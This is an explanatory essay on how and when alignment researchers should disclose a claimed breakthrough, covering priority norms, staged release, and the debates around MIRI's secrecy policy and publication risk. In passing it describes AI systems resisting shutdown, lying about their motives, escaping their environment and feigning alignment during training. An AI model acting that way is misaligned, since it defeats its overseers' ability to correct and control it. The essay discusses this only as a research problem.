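# Who should be told first about an alignment breakthrough: disclosure, priority and credit in AI alignment research

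## What it means to publish an alignment breakthrough first

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Researchers distinguish alignment from capabilities, which are the things a system can do, whether or not anyone wants it to. For example, being able to write a working computer virus is a capability, but whether a chatbot writes one after its developer has trained it to refuse is a matter of alignment. Alignment researchers work independently, at universities and non-profit institutes, and at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

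Nobody has produced a solution to alignment that the field accepts. A person who thought they had one, or a large piece of one, would have to decide whom to tell. Publication would let every developer use the result to make its systems safer. But some of what makes a system safer also makes it more useful, so the same paper could speed up the development that worries alignment researchers. Telling only one company, or nobody, has drawbacks too. The meaning of "publish first" depends on what counts as a breakthrough and what publication should come before.

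### What would count as a solution

In the first essay of a series on how to solve the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith bases his definition on two goals. The first, Safety, means avoiding a "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems go rogue on such a scale that they become the dominant actors on the planet. An AI system goes rogue, in his terms, when it seeks power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended, for example by resisting shutdown, lying about its motives, or trying to escape the environment it runs in. The second, Benefits, means gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, which is AI vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. The core of the problem is that pursuing Benefits can lead to failure on Safety.

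To solve the problem, people must achieve both goals, build superintelligent AI agents, and become able to draw out those agents' main useful abilities safely. The last two conditions separate solving the problem from other ways of not failing at it. If nobody builds superintelligent agents, people have avoided the problem. If people build them but can trust them only with mathematics research in a very restrictive environment, they have handled it.

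Carlsmith's definition describes a state of the world in which superintelligent agents exist and behave well, so no one can publish a solution in his sense. A researcher today can publish a method and claim that it would work on superintelligent agents. An alignment breakthrough, meaning a result whose author claims that it solves the problem or a large part of it, therefore includes a forecast, which readers have to judge along with the experiments.

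Carlsmith's standard is also lower than some others. He doesn't require a method to keep working up to the most powerful AI anyone could build, to let a careful developer keep pace with a reckless one, or to rule out loss of control permanently. Nor does he require AI systems to fully share the values people would hold after unlimited reflection. In most of these cases, his reason is roughly that people with safe superintelligent help could use it to work on the harder versions. But someone with a stricter standard will call a result partial that Carlsmith might call a solution, even if they agree on everything the method does. A footnote in *Honorable AI*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests that alignment is probably the wrong kind of thing to solve, and is instead an "infinite endeavor of growing more capable wisely", which would make every result a partial advance.

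Suppose a researcher finds a training method that reliably stops current models from resisting shutdown. This would be a real but partial advance, because it addresses only one of many rogue behaviours and nobody knows whether it would work on much more capable systems. Suppose also that the method works by making models follow long instructions more faithfully. It would then improve capabilities too, since a model that follows long instructions is a better product.

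Carlsmith stresses that one actor having a solution is very far from enough. By the time the first actor succeeds, a rogue system may already be loose, or the actor may have too small a share of overall power, or its method may be too slow and costly to use while less cautious competitors are still racing. He mentions sharing safety techniques as one way to make caution easier for everyone else. This is a reason for the discoverer to share a method, though it leaves open whether to publish it or share it through some narrower channel.

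### Before a sale, before rivals, or the safety part first

People can mean three different things by publishing first, and the things can pull against each other.

They may mean publishing before a sale. Our researcher makes the shutdown method public before selling or giving it to any one company, so that no company gets it exclusively. The argument that openness keeps power from concentrating in a few firms is about this kind of publishing first. So is the question of whether a promise to publish can hold, because such a promise is hard to keep when an employer objects or a buyer makes an offer.

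Publishing first may mean publishing before rivals do. The researcher is then competing for priority, which is recognition as the first to have found a result. Scientists say a researcher has been scooped when a rival working on the same thing publishes first. The disputes over premature claims (results announced before the evidence supports them) and over who gets the credit both concern this competition. The difficulty of checking a claimed solution matters whatever "first" means, but it matters most here because a rival can publish while the researcher is still testing.

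Or they may mean publishing the safety part of a finding before the part that makes AI more capable. The dispute over whether publication speeds up dangerous AI depends on whether the two parts can be separated, and much of the argument for review before release is about who should decide where to separate them. In our example they may be inseparable, because the same training procedure produces both the shutdown behaviour and the better instruction-following.

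A researcher can satisfy one of these and fail another. If she hurries to beat a rival, she may release the whole method, including the capability side. If she holds the capability side back for a year of review, she may still publish before any sale, but a rival may post the same result in the meantime. So two people who disagree about whether a breakthrough should come out "first" may mean different things by the word.

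### The four routes open to an individual

*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) splits the release of research into content (what comes out), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). The paper is about misuse of AI research in general and was written in the year the AI company OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, but the split works just as well for an alignment result. An individual's four main routes differ in more than one of these respects.

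Open publication sends the result to everyone at once, but it can leave a good deal out. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that few researchers always publish fully runnable systems, and that papers often lack the models, data and code needed for straightforward replication. Our researcher could describe her shutdown experiments, keep the training code to herself, and still have published by the field's ordinary standards.

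In staged disclosure, a researcher first shows the result to a few reviewers, then releases it more widely under stated conditions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) works out one version as part of its proposed evidence standards, ECAISA, which include four levels of disclosure. At the second level, she shares model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), prompts or evaluation records with vetted replicators, who accept terms on how they may use them. At the third, she puts on record that she is withholding something and why, then releases the material once the risk has fallen or a safeguard exists. The proposal compares this to the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and data on adverse events but keep the recipe secret. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but a drug trial reveals little about how to synthesise the drug, whereas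 a skilled competitor may learn quite a lot about a new kind of training from a detailed account of how the trained model behaves.

A discoverer can transfer an alignment method privately to a frontier developer by selling it, giving it away or taking a job there. These companies train the systems on which the method would eventually have to work, and they have the computing power to test it at full scale. But the company then controls what is disclosed and when. It may publish the method or keep it as a trade secret, and the discoverer may have no say. One danger of reduced openness that Whittlestone and Ovadya list is that a few wealthy groups and nations could gain disproportionate control over advances in AI. Private transfer runs that risk more directly than the other routes.

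The remaining route is to tell nobody. A researcher might choose secrecy if she believes she holds an exfohazard, alignment researchers' word for information that does harm if it becomes widely known, though not to the person who holds it. Secrecy leaves the other routes open, at least until somebody else finds the same thing, whereas publication can't be undone. She can even protect her claim to priority by publicly posting a hash commitment, a short digital fingerprint of a document. When she later reveals the document, anyone can confirm that it matches the fingerprint and so existed when she posted it. Until then, the fingerprint gives other researchers nothing to test or use.

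### Where claims appear

Publishing an alignment claim is easy because the places where such claims usually appear do little checking beforehand. On arXiv, where most AI papers first appear, volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic and has the form of a scholarly paper, but no referee tests the results. Newcomers may need an established author to endorse them. On LessWrong, which hosts a large share of informal alignment writing, moderators screen newcomers' first contributions, and after that the scrutiny comes from readers' votes and comments. Its sister site, the Alignment Forum, restricts membership, so it filters authors more than individual claims.

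A company may review its blog posts rigorously, but it also gains from the announcements. Press-release services mostly check the sender's identity, the format and the legal risk. Claims published in any of these places may still be right, but the date on a post shows when somebody made a claim and is very weak evidence of whether it is right.

Peer-reviewed conferences and journals ask outside experts to read a paper before accepting it. But AI researchers commonly post a preprint first, and the preprint establishes the date of the result. *An alignment journal coming soon* announces a philanthropically funded journal for alignment research, with an advisory board that includes Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Such a journal could add a check that the faster venues lack, but researchers would still have a reason to use those venues, because the wish to establish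 priority is older than the websites that now serve it.

### Recognition as the scientist's only property

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) described four norms that he thought scientists hold each other to. He called one of them "communism", in the broad sense of common ownership. Scientific findings come from collaboration between past and present generations, so they belong to the community. Neither Boyle nor his heirs own Boyle's law. A discoverer's only property in a finding is the recognition and esteem that others give for it. Where science works tolerably well as an institution, that esteem roughly matches the size of the contribution.

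On Merton's account, scientists care intensely about priority because it is all they can own, so the long quarrel over whether Newton or Leibniz had invented the calculus is a normal product of the system. Scientists also have to publish, because nobody can give credit for a discovery they have never heard of. Merton's example of someone who broke this rule is Henry Cavendish, an English scientist who did not share important discoveries. People admired his talent, and perhaps his modesty. But withholding a finding brings condemnation even when the scientist has nothing to gain by it, and Merton quotes Aldous Huxley's judgement that such a man is "selfish and anti-social".

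The priority rule adds to the pressure. Under this scientific custom, whoever makes a discovery known first gets all or most of the credit, so a researcher who waits six months to run more tests may end up with a better paper and almost no credit. The incentive is already clear in Merton's essay, and economists have since modelled the race formally.

Merton's account fits an independent researcher with a grant fairly well, but not an employee of a frontier developer, who also has a salary, possibly shares, and a contract that may make the finding the company's property. Merton anticipated this conflict. He thought the scientific norm was incompatible with treating technology as private property. He also noted that some scientists, including Einstein, had taken out patents, and that some of them did so to keep their work available to the public, which makes those patents a forerunner of publishing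 before a sale.

The norm fits alignment research less well when it comes to secrecy. The only complaint against Cavendish's silence was that it deprived other people of something useful, whereas an alignment researcher who keeps quiet may say that publishing would itself do harm. In a footnote added after the war, Merton observed that Hiroshima had made many more scientists aware of the social consequences of their work, but his account of the norm makes no exception for dangerous findings. Those who favour withholding such findings therefore have to argue for one.

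### What individuals have pledged

A search found no standing pledge by individual researchers to publish an alignment breakthrough. The closest is a personal commitment in Tekofsky's *Research Principles for 6 Months of AI Alignment Studies* (2022). At the start of a research grant, she publicly promised to share her work in progress, including her confusions, and to document both her dead ends and her successes. She worried that social rewards would bend her research towards whatever won approval, and thought stating her principles in advance would guard against this. But the promise lasted six months and concerned honesty in day-to-day work. It didn't cover what she would do with a dangerous result or an offer from a company.

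Other pledges and open letters in the field are about different things. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that employees of frontier developers make a conditional pledge about a coordinated work stoppage. In *Luc Brinkman's Shortform*, Brinkman suggests a pledge for people moving into AI safety careers and calls it a very early idea. In a letter that SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July, AI company staff asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*, the "Right to Warn" letter asked companies to let employees voice concerns about risk in public, as long as they protected trade secrets. An unpublished alignment method could well be a trade secret, so employees might be no freer to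 publish one even if every company accepted that letter.

The norm of publishing first therefore consists of arguments, the policies of particular organisations, and habits. The habits are strong. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite AI researchers' backlash against a closed-access journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and the top conferences that require authors to share code and data. But these habits developed in AI research in general, around results that few people thought dangerous to share.

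## The case for publishing openly and early

By 2023, some alignment researchers thought their own results were dangerous to share. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023), an essay on LessWrong, attacks that caution. According to the essay, people who had set out to reduce the risk from AI now treated delay as a goal in itself, and were so afraid of shortening timelines (forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive) that they hesitated to publish even alignment work.

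Supporters of publication mainly argue that one person's silence slows AI very little, that researchers who can't talk freely do worse work, that outsiders find errors insiders miss, and that a method protects nobody until the people who build AI systems can use it.

### How much one person's silence slows AI

The essay sorts attempts to slow AI by whom they affect. Government enforcement, through regulation or a ban, affects everyone, or at least a large group of people who may not care about AI risk. Voluntary coordination, such as an agreement between OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to halt capability work for a time, affects only organisations that already worry about the risk. Individual withdrawal is one person holding back, for example by turning down a job at an AI company or leaving an alignment result unpublished.

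The essay argues that individual withdrawal can only delay AI, not stop it, because the people who don't worry will carry on. Meanwhile, the teams that build AI lose their most careful members and never see some of the alignment research. But the claim that withdrawal does more harm than good depends on the length of the delay, which the essay doesn't estimate and leaves readers to judge for themselves. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, accepted in the comments that the harms were real but wanted people to weigh each case separately, and sometimes to wait until somebody else had published the idea.

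A commenter in *Seth Herd's Shortform* suggests that withholding a capability idea probably delays others only briefly. People working on capabilities outnumber alignment researchers by more than ten to one, so an alignment researcher is unlikely to have a key capability idea that all of them have missed, or to be the only one who has it for long. The commenter cites the alignment company Conjecture, which kept quiet about chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers) for a month or two. Several other people came up with the idea independently in that time.

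If somebody else is about to publish, though, the researcher's paper also does less good. The argument favours publishing only if others would soon find the capability half of her result but not the alignment half. That is plausible when ten times as many people are looking for capability gains as for alignment gains. The argument fails for the shutdown method described earlier, because anyone who found one half would also have found the other.

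Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of models on human feedback, has put rough numbers on the side effects of safety research as a whole. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, another LessWrong post, reproduces them:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. He puts it at 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety work.
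- B is how much those researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. His guess is 10%.
- C is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. He takes 10.

When safety researchers advance their own field by one month, they also advance capabilities by A × B months. On these guesses, the harm equals A × B × C months of lost safety progress, or between 0.01 and 0.1 months, which is at most a tenth of the benefit.

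A single result can be very different from the average. If C is 10, a paper that brings alignment forward by a year does net harm if it also brings capabilities forward by more than about five weeks. A breakthrough might well exceed that threshold, and nobody can measure either effect in advance. Christiano also expected C to rise as the wider world began to prepare for AI, which would lower the threshold.

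### What researchers lose when they can't talk freely

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* also predicts that fear of publishing will lead researchers to avoid topics that might help capabilities and to stop discussing their work freely with each other. The essay argues that nobody can work out how to build an aligned general intelligence without learning how to build a general intelligence. Promising alignment work will therefore have implications for capabilities, and researchers who avoid all such work will avoid the work most likely to succeed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute keeps most of its results internal by default, and the essay quotes an insider there who thought it had been too cautious and should have shared more.

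How persuasive this is depends on what one thinks alignment research involves. In the comments, the essayist expects it to resemble ordinary AI research and not to be very hard, but has little confidence in either prediction. One commenter replied that the best alignment work is theoretical and needs no large models. If so, researchers could pause the riskier experiments and lose little.

Employees of AI companies face a related problem. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications. He says people who doubt that a paper will be cleared wonder, "Why would I pour all this time into it?" This is only one anonymous account, but the problem it describes is easy to miss because there is no unpublished paper to point to when nobody starts the project.

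Caution about publishing may harm newcomers most. A newcomer wrote *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* as a plea for caution, having noticed that people developing an idea tell themselves it could matter, then tell themselves it's probably no good when they want to justify publishing it. The post urged them to work through a version of Christiano's three factors and think carefully about whom to show the work to. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained models), objected that people new to the field "wildly overthink the harms of publishing". He added that their early ideas are very likely to be wrong, which is a normal part of learning, and that the anxiety makes them more likely to leave. A later commenter pointed out that even having to ask a well-known researcher before every blog post would lead people to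 write fewer posts.

The author answered that a mistaken decision to publish can be irreversible. The reply was that almost any comment on the internet is irreversible too, and that one needs some reason to expect large consequences. In a note now at the top of the post, the author writes that they no longer endorse it as strongly and agree with Nanda. They had been too new to the field to judge how dangerous a piece of research might be, and their determination never to advance capabilities even slightly had held back their own progress. They still think that research that blatantly advances capabilities should not be published.

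Nanda's criticism is about people's first projects, and a real breakthrough would be an exception. The discussion allows for this, since a researcher whose experienced colleagues think the work is excellent can ask those colleagues whether it worries them. But a newcomer is likely to be just as excited about a mistaken breakthrough as about a real one. Mistaken breakthroughs are far more common, and publishing one does little harm and may be the quickest way to find the mistake.

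This argument is a strong reason to share early, since colleagues can improve a project only if they hear about it before it's finished. It's a weaker reason to share with everyone, because an established researcher could get much of the benefit from a private circle of colleagues. But a newcomer usually has no such circle, and posting in public is one of the few ways to find one.

### What a small circle misses

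Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, used to think that openness about advanced AI would encourage a race that somebody who cut corners on safety would win. In the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he says he now thinks the race is largely happening anyway, and he has come to worry more about secrecy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task.) If a company trained such a system in secret, a few dozen people would have to work out whether it was aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to believe. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that this group believes is aligned. He guesses that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the problem.

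A researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, describes working in a small circle in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). METR was preparing a public report on the risk of AI companies losing control of their systems. The companies could redact what they had told METR, so for months only a tiny group there could discuss all the evidence. In one exercise the group was a single employee, who gave nothing away in meetings with his manager for three weeks. Once METR could talk to a wider range of peers, "a whole host of new considerations and framings" came up. This is one team's impression, with no count of the errors caught, but the researcher had worked under both conditions.

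OpenAI gives a similar reason for the alignment research blog it launched in December 2025. OpenAI's *Hello World* says the blog is for ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper, because open discussion is a critical step in testing and improving them. In *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, one of OpenAI's alignment researchers adds that she had found more safety research at the company than she expected, and that much of it had no outlet.

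METR's example involves a wider group of experts, which need not have included the general public. Kokotajlo doesn't propose full openness either. He would keep the model weights secure, but he would tell the public what the newest systems can do, let them read the company's case for the systems' safety, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models. He and the METR researcher are mainly concerned with evidence held by companies. An individual with a new training method is in a different position, because outsiders can't check the method without learning how to use it.

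The METR researcher's ideal, total research transparency, would go much further and let everyone see nearly everything that any AI researcher can see, except the weights and some sensitive data. But the idea comes from the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI and could agree to ban research they found dangerous. If a published method turned out to speed up capabilities, the two governments could restrict its use, whereas someone who publishes alone today can't count on anyone to do that.

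Outsiders should see a method before any developer relies on it, so that they can look for errors. By this argument, an extra month of private testing before that deadline does little harm.

### Who has to know before a method protects anyone

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, gives a reason to share methods widely: "we want every AGI developer to use the world's best alignment techniques". Any developer of sufficiently powerful AI might lose control of it, and the consequences could reach everyone. An alignment method protects only against failures in systems whose developers use it, and they can't use a method they don't know about. Anyone who has a good method should therefore share it with all of them. OpenAI promised to share its alignment research openly "when it's safe to do so", which leaves it free to withhold some.

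*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* applies this reasoning to rival states. If the United States classified a better way to detect deceptive outputs, its adversaries would keep using less safe methods, and someone would be as likely as before to lose control of an AI system. Publishing the method would make the adversaries safer too, and the United States would keep its lead because alignment methods don't help anyone train bigger models.

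That last step is doubtful. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred InstructGPT, a model trained with human feedback to follow instructions, to a model a hundred times larger without this training. A competitor doesn't need a bigger model if a method makes its existing one that much more useful. Competitors also have more reason to adopt a method that does this, so the alignment methods that spread most easily may also be the ones that improve capabilities most.

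The argument from adoption is only a reason to tell developers. Our researcher could write to every frontier developer on the same day and tell nobody else. The companies already have a body for sharing safety information, the Frontier Model Forum. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025), a LessWrong post, describes an agreement drafted there in March 2025, in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft committed to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. But from what is public, the agreement doesn't seem to cover methods for dealing with those threats, such as alignment techniques, and it's unclear how binding it is.

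The post also lists reasons why a company might keep a safety result to itself. It might want a reputation as the only safe developer, or a head start if the law tightens. It might also find the method too expensive to use and fear criticism for not using it. If only developers know about such a method, nobody outside can ask why they aren't using it.

The evidence that AI companies hoard safety results for these reasons is thin. The post relies on differing accounts from a handful of current and former employees, and accepts that ordinary causes such as lack of time probably explain most unpublished work. It cites clearer evidence from the autonomous vehicle industry, where people interviewed by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge for their companies. A comment on *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that AI companies also probably won't want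 to publish their work on scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check unaided) by default, because it is so useful for capabilities. This work makes up much of their safety research.

Private letters also wouldn't reach developers who don't exist yet. One commenter on *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that success means solving alignment, getting every frontier developer to adopt the solution, and making sure nobody later builds an equally powerful system without it. The commenter doubts that a small group "carefully not talking to anyone else" could do the first, and is certain it couldn't do the other two.

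The argument from adoption rules out an exclusive sale to one company. But it allows some delay, because developers need the method only in time to use it on the systems it was designed for, and a staged release could reach them by then. It also gives the researcher no reason to race a rival, because if the rival posts the same method a week before she does, every developer gets it a week sooner.

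## The case for withholding, and the evidence on whether publication speeds up AI

Some alignment researchers think that even a valuable alignment result should usually stay private. They care less about the speed of alignment research than about whether it finishes before somebody builds superintelligent AI. They therefore think a researcher should publish a new result only if it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities.

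### Which research finishes first

Suppose, using invented dates, that if our researcher publishes nothing, some company will build superintelligent AI in January 2036 and alignment researchers will have a solution in January 2040. She could publish either paper A or paper B. Paper A would bring the solution forward by two years and superintelligent AI by six months. Paper B would bring the solution forward by six months and superintelligent AI by a year.

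| | Superintelligent AI | Alignment solution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| She publishes nothing | January 2036 | January 2040 | 4 years |
| She publishes paper A | July 2035 | January 2038 | 2.5 years |
| She publishes paper B | January 2035 | July 2039 | 4.5 years |

Both papers bring a solution closer, so both are useful alignment research in the ordinary sense. But paper A narrows the gap by 18 months, while paper B widens it by six months. Although paper A doesn't close the gap, it is still worth publishing by this test, because nobody knows the real dates and a smaller gap leaves less for regulation, luck or other people's research to make up.

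People who favour withholding expect most papers to look like paper B. They think it's much harder to build an aligned superintelligence than to build any superintelligence, and that many more people, with much more money, are working on the easier task. So they expect most readers who can use a finding about how AI works to use it to build more capable systems. They also suspect that alignment researchers, having thought harder about the problem, already have more of the ideas they need and gain less from each new one. It seems at least as likely that alignment researchers gain more. A capability researcher can test an idea by checking whether the model's score goes up. An alignment researcher who wants to know whether some future system would deceive people often has no such test, and depends more on colleagues to point out mistakes.

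On the strictest version of this view, even a small push in the wrong direction is reason to withhold. This applies even to ideas that are already public, since most people haven't noticed most public ideas and a new post draws attention to one of them. The view is consistent, but it requires a judgement that researchers can rarely make. A typical paper has a tiny effect on both dates, and its author would have to know which effect was larger. Steven Byrnes, who decides case by case what to publish, wrote in the comments on *I Would Have Solved Alignment* that he never knows whether he is making the right decisions, and never will.

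The test also gives equal weight to a month of capability progress and a month of alignment progress. Paul Christiano's rough estimate, discussed above, treated the first as ten times as bad as the second is good. With that weight even paper A does net harm, because six months of faster capabilities would cancel out 60 months of alignment progress and the paper adds only 24. The extra weight makes sense if the years before superintelligence are also useful for other things, such as writing laws. Christiano's estimate still favoured safety research on average, because he thought its side effects on capabilities were very small. Someone can therefore hold a stricter standard than the withholders and still be more relaxed about publishing.

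The case for withholding also depends on how hard alignment is. A participant in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a written dialogue on LessWrong, compares two kinds of research. One advances alignment quickly but also advances capabilities a lot. The other advances alignment slowly and capabilities hardly at all. If alignment is fairly easy, the first kind solves it before reaching AGI. If alignment is very hard, the first kind reaches AGI before solving alignment, and only the second would have worked.

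This explains why two people can agree on all of a paper's effects and still disagree about publishing it. But the chart shows only the movement that alignment research causes. Capability researchers are also moving the field to the right, so someone on the steep, slow route may run out of time even if their own work didn't make things worse.

Even strict withholders usually accept publishing work on what goals an AI system should have, including the relevant moral philosophy and decision theory, because it gives little help to anyone building a system. They worry more about methods for getting a system to adopt a goal, such as the shutdown method from our earlier example. Any breakthrough that developers could use would probably have to include such a method.

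### A steering method works for whoever holds it

*Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, another LessWrong essay, is about what happens if alignment succeeds. A method that reliably points an AI system at universal flourishing would also let its owner point the system at something else, such as one government's permanent rule. The essay's argument is based on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal.

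The argument depends on how much information a goal contains. A description of a perfect world would take many thousands of bits, and alignment tools are good to the extent that they let people write those bits into a system accurately. A description of a hell would take about as many, because it is much the same description with the sign reversed. So building either world requires good tools, and people with tools good enough to build one could also build the other.

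The essayist doesn't trust governments, companies or the general public with that choice, and thinks some of what they might build would be worse than extinction. The essayist would leave the decision to a few philosophically educated altruists, "probably sampled from this community". Few people outside the community will find that reassuring. One commenter replied that the main task is to prevent any single moment of total control, whoever would have it. Another doubted that the argument applies to systems that learn mostly from human writing, since nobody may be able to point such systems at arbitrary goals.

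The essay mainly warns against telling the public and politicians what aligned AI would make possible, but its reasoning applies more strongly to a working alignment method. It also complicates the case for helping rival states align their systems. A method that makes another country less likely to lose control of its AI also makes that country more likely to get what it wants from it. This is an improvement only if the country's aims are less harmful than an AI that nobody controls. The essayist thinks the uncontrolled AI is often preferable, a view most people would not share.

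This argument also does not favour private transfer over publication. A researcher who gives the method to one company puts that company's executives in the position the essayist fears. If she publishes it, several companies and governments can use it, and each may stop the others from getting everything their own way. Only complete secrecy would keep the method from all of them, and it would work only until somebody else found the method.

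### When a partial solution looks complete

An alignment result that doesn't advance capabilities could still do harm if developers overestimated it. Suppose our researcher finds a reliable way to write down the right objective for an AI system. Her method does nothing about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training because that serves some other goal, which it pursues once it can. Several well-funded companies decide that her method is all they need and go ahead with building their systems. If they finish before anyone solves the rest of the alignment problem, the world might have been safer without her paper.

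The two finish dates don't capture this danger, because the paper brings alignment closer and leaves capabilities alone. The companies simply stop waiting.

She could publish the method with an account of what it leaves out. That would work for readers who accept that the missing part is a real problem. But many people doubt that deceptive alignment will ever occur in practice, and they would discount the warning. They are also the people most likely to think the method is complete.

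A better reply is that most developers aren't waiting for an alignment solution before they build. If a company would build the system with or without an alignment method, a partial method can't make it less careful and might help. This applies even to a company that expects to need a full solution one day but thinks its present system is too weak to be dangerous. The argument for withholding a method works only if someone would hold back without it. A regulator deciding whether to allow a new system seems a more likely example than a company in a race.

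Every alignment result so far is partial, so a researcher who hid partial solutions would also have to find the complete one without outside help or criticism. The danger of false reassurance is at most a reason to show some results to five or twenty people before everyone else. The best candidates for this early sharing are results that clearly solve one narrow problem but don't help with harder ones, and that have a good chance of impressing people who can't tell these problems apart.

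### Waiting for somebody else to publish

Byrnes also argues, in a comment on *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, that withholding often sacrifices little. Some ideas, if true, are ones that people will have to discover while building AGI. Byrnes calls it a clear win for an alignment researcher who has such an idea early to keep it private and go on thinking about it. Somebody else will eventually publish the idea, and the researcher can then publish the alignment work that depends on it.

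This argument is good for capability ideas that alignment researchers happen to have, but much weaker for an alignment breakthrough. People can build AGI without knowing how to align it, so others may never need to find a particular alignment method. If our researcher waits for a rival to publish her method, it may be too late to use it. The shutdown method may be an exception, since companies will probably find it while trying to make models follow instructions better.

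The essayist told Byrnes that most people would do better to stop worrying about timelines and ask only how to reduce the risk from AI. The essayist argued that several biases inflate the worry: people fear making things worse more than they look forward to making them better, feel more responsible for what they do than for what they fail to do, and, when afraid, find speculative harms more believable than speculative benefits.

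These biases are real, but a researcher with a breakthrough also wants the result to be important and wants credit for it, which biases her in the opposite direction. She can't tell from either set of biases which of her estimates is wrong.

### What happened at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has tried withholding research for longer than most organisations, and has explained the practice more fully. In its *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI announced that most of its research would become "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

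At the time, MIRI's researchers were doing what they called deconfusion. They thought the field couldn't yet state the alignment problem precisely, and they were looking for concepts that would let it do so. They didn't know which of two kinds of insight the work would produce.

One kind of alignment insight resembles interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so that the user knows how large the error could be. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but not faster. MIRI thought that if alignment insights were like this, it should spread them as widely as possible. The other kind resembles probability theory. Nobody can get a computer to recognise cats from probability theory alone, but the people who discovered machine learning relied on it heavily. An alignment insight like that could open up a new line of capability research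 five or ten years later. Since MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind it had, it favoured delaying publication, potentially for a very long time.

MIRI noted that this reason for secrecy is weaker if AGI is close, because a theoretical insight then has little time to influence capability research. It wasn't willing to rely on that in 2018. But *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* reports that in an autumn 2023 poll, which most of MIRI's researchers answered, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. Anyone who expects AGI within a few years has more reason to fear a method that a company could use next month than what abstract theory might lead to.

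The 2018 rule was also meant to help people think. Researchers at MIRI had noticed themselves flinching from ideas whose capability implications they hadn't yet worked out. They reported thinking more freely in closed retreats, where everybody knew that nothing would leave the room. This can be true even if secrecy also stops researchers from talking, as some complain. Having to judge whether an idea is dangerous as soon as they have it inhibits people, and MIRI postponed that judgement until just before release. A researcher who never worries about whether publishing is dangerous gets the same relief, and she also gets outside criticism, which people in a closed room don't.

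MIRI accepted that the rule would make it harder to work with outsiders on the same problems, but it didn't expect other people to miss much. It compared its early results to Michael Faraday's journals, because most scientists could safely ignore Faraday's ideas on electricity until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations.

Thomas Kwa, the insider quoted in the 2023 essay as saying there was too much caution, described how secrecy worked on a small team he joined at MIRI in September 2022. Nate Soares, a senior researcher there, mentored the team but didn't share most of his detailed ideas with it, because he thought they were close to capability insights. He also thought that good researchers could manage without these ideas, and that the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk of sharing them.

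The team understood that they needed Soares's approval to pass on what he did share with them. But the project was meant to help them absorb his way of thinking, so they couldn't easily separate their own ideas from his. Before sharing anything, they would have needed a long conversation about where each part had come from. According to *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, this discouraged them from sharing at all. When they finally talked to an outside researcher, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had heard them earlier.

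Soares later said that he had left decisions about sharing to one team member, Vivek Hebbar, and that he had perhaps not made this clear to the others. If so, the team was more secretive than anyone had asked. This is a predictable drawback of secrecy rules, since people who aren't sure what they may say usually say less.

In the comments on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a member of the team tried to estimate the danger that all this was meant to prevent:

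- The chance that Soares's way of thinking would be useful for capabilities was about 15%.
- If it was useful, the chance that it would spread to capability researchers was about 15% if the team was careful, and 50% if members talked to lots of people without publishing.

Multiplying these gives a risk of roughly 2% to 8%. The commenter stressed that every number was very rough, and had once put the first figure at 45%, which would triple the result. A risk of this size could still justify silence if the team had little chance of a large success, because the expected benefit of sharing would also be small. But the estimate assumes that the ideas were good. Kwa concluded that a team as stuck as his probably had few dangerous secrets and badly needed advice.

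In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research MIRI had begun in 2017, and had mostly withheld, had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to continue it as their main effort. Outsiders never saw most of the results, so they can't tell how much secrecy contributed to the failure, and the problem may simply have been too hard.

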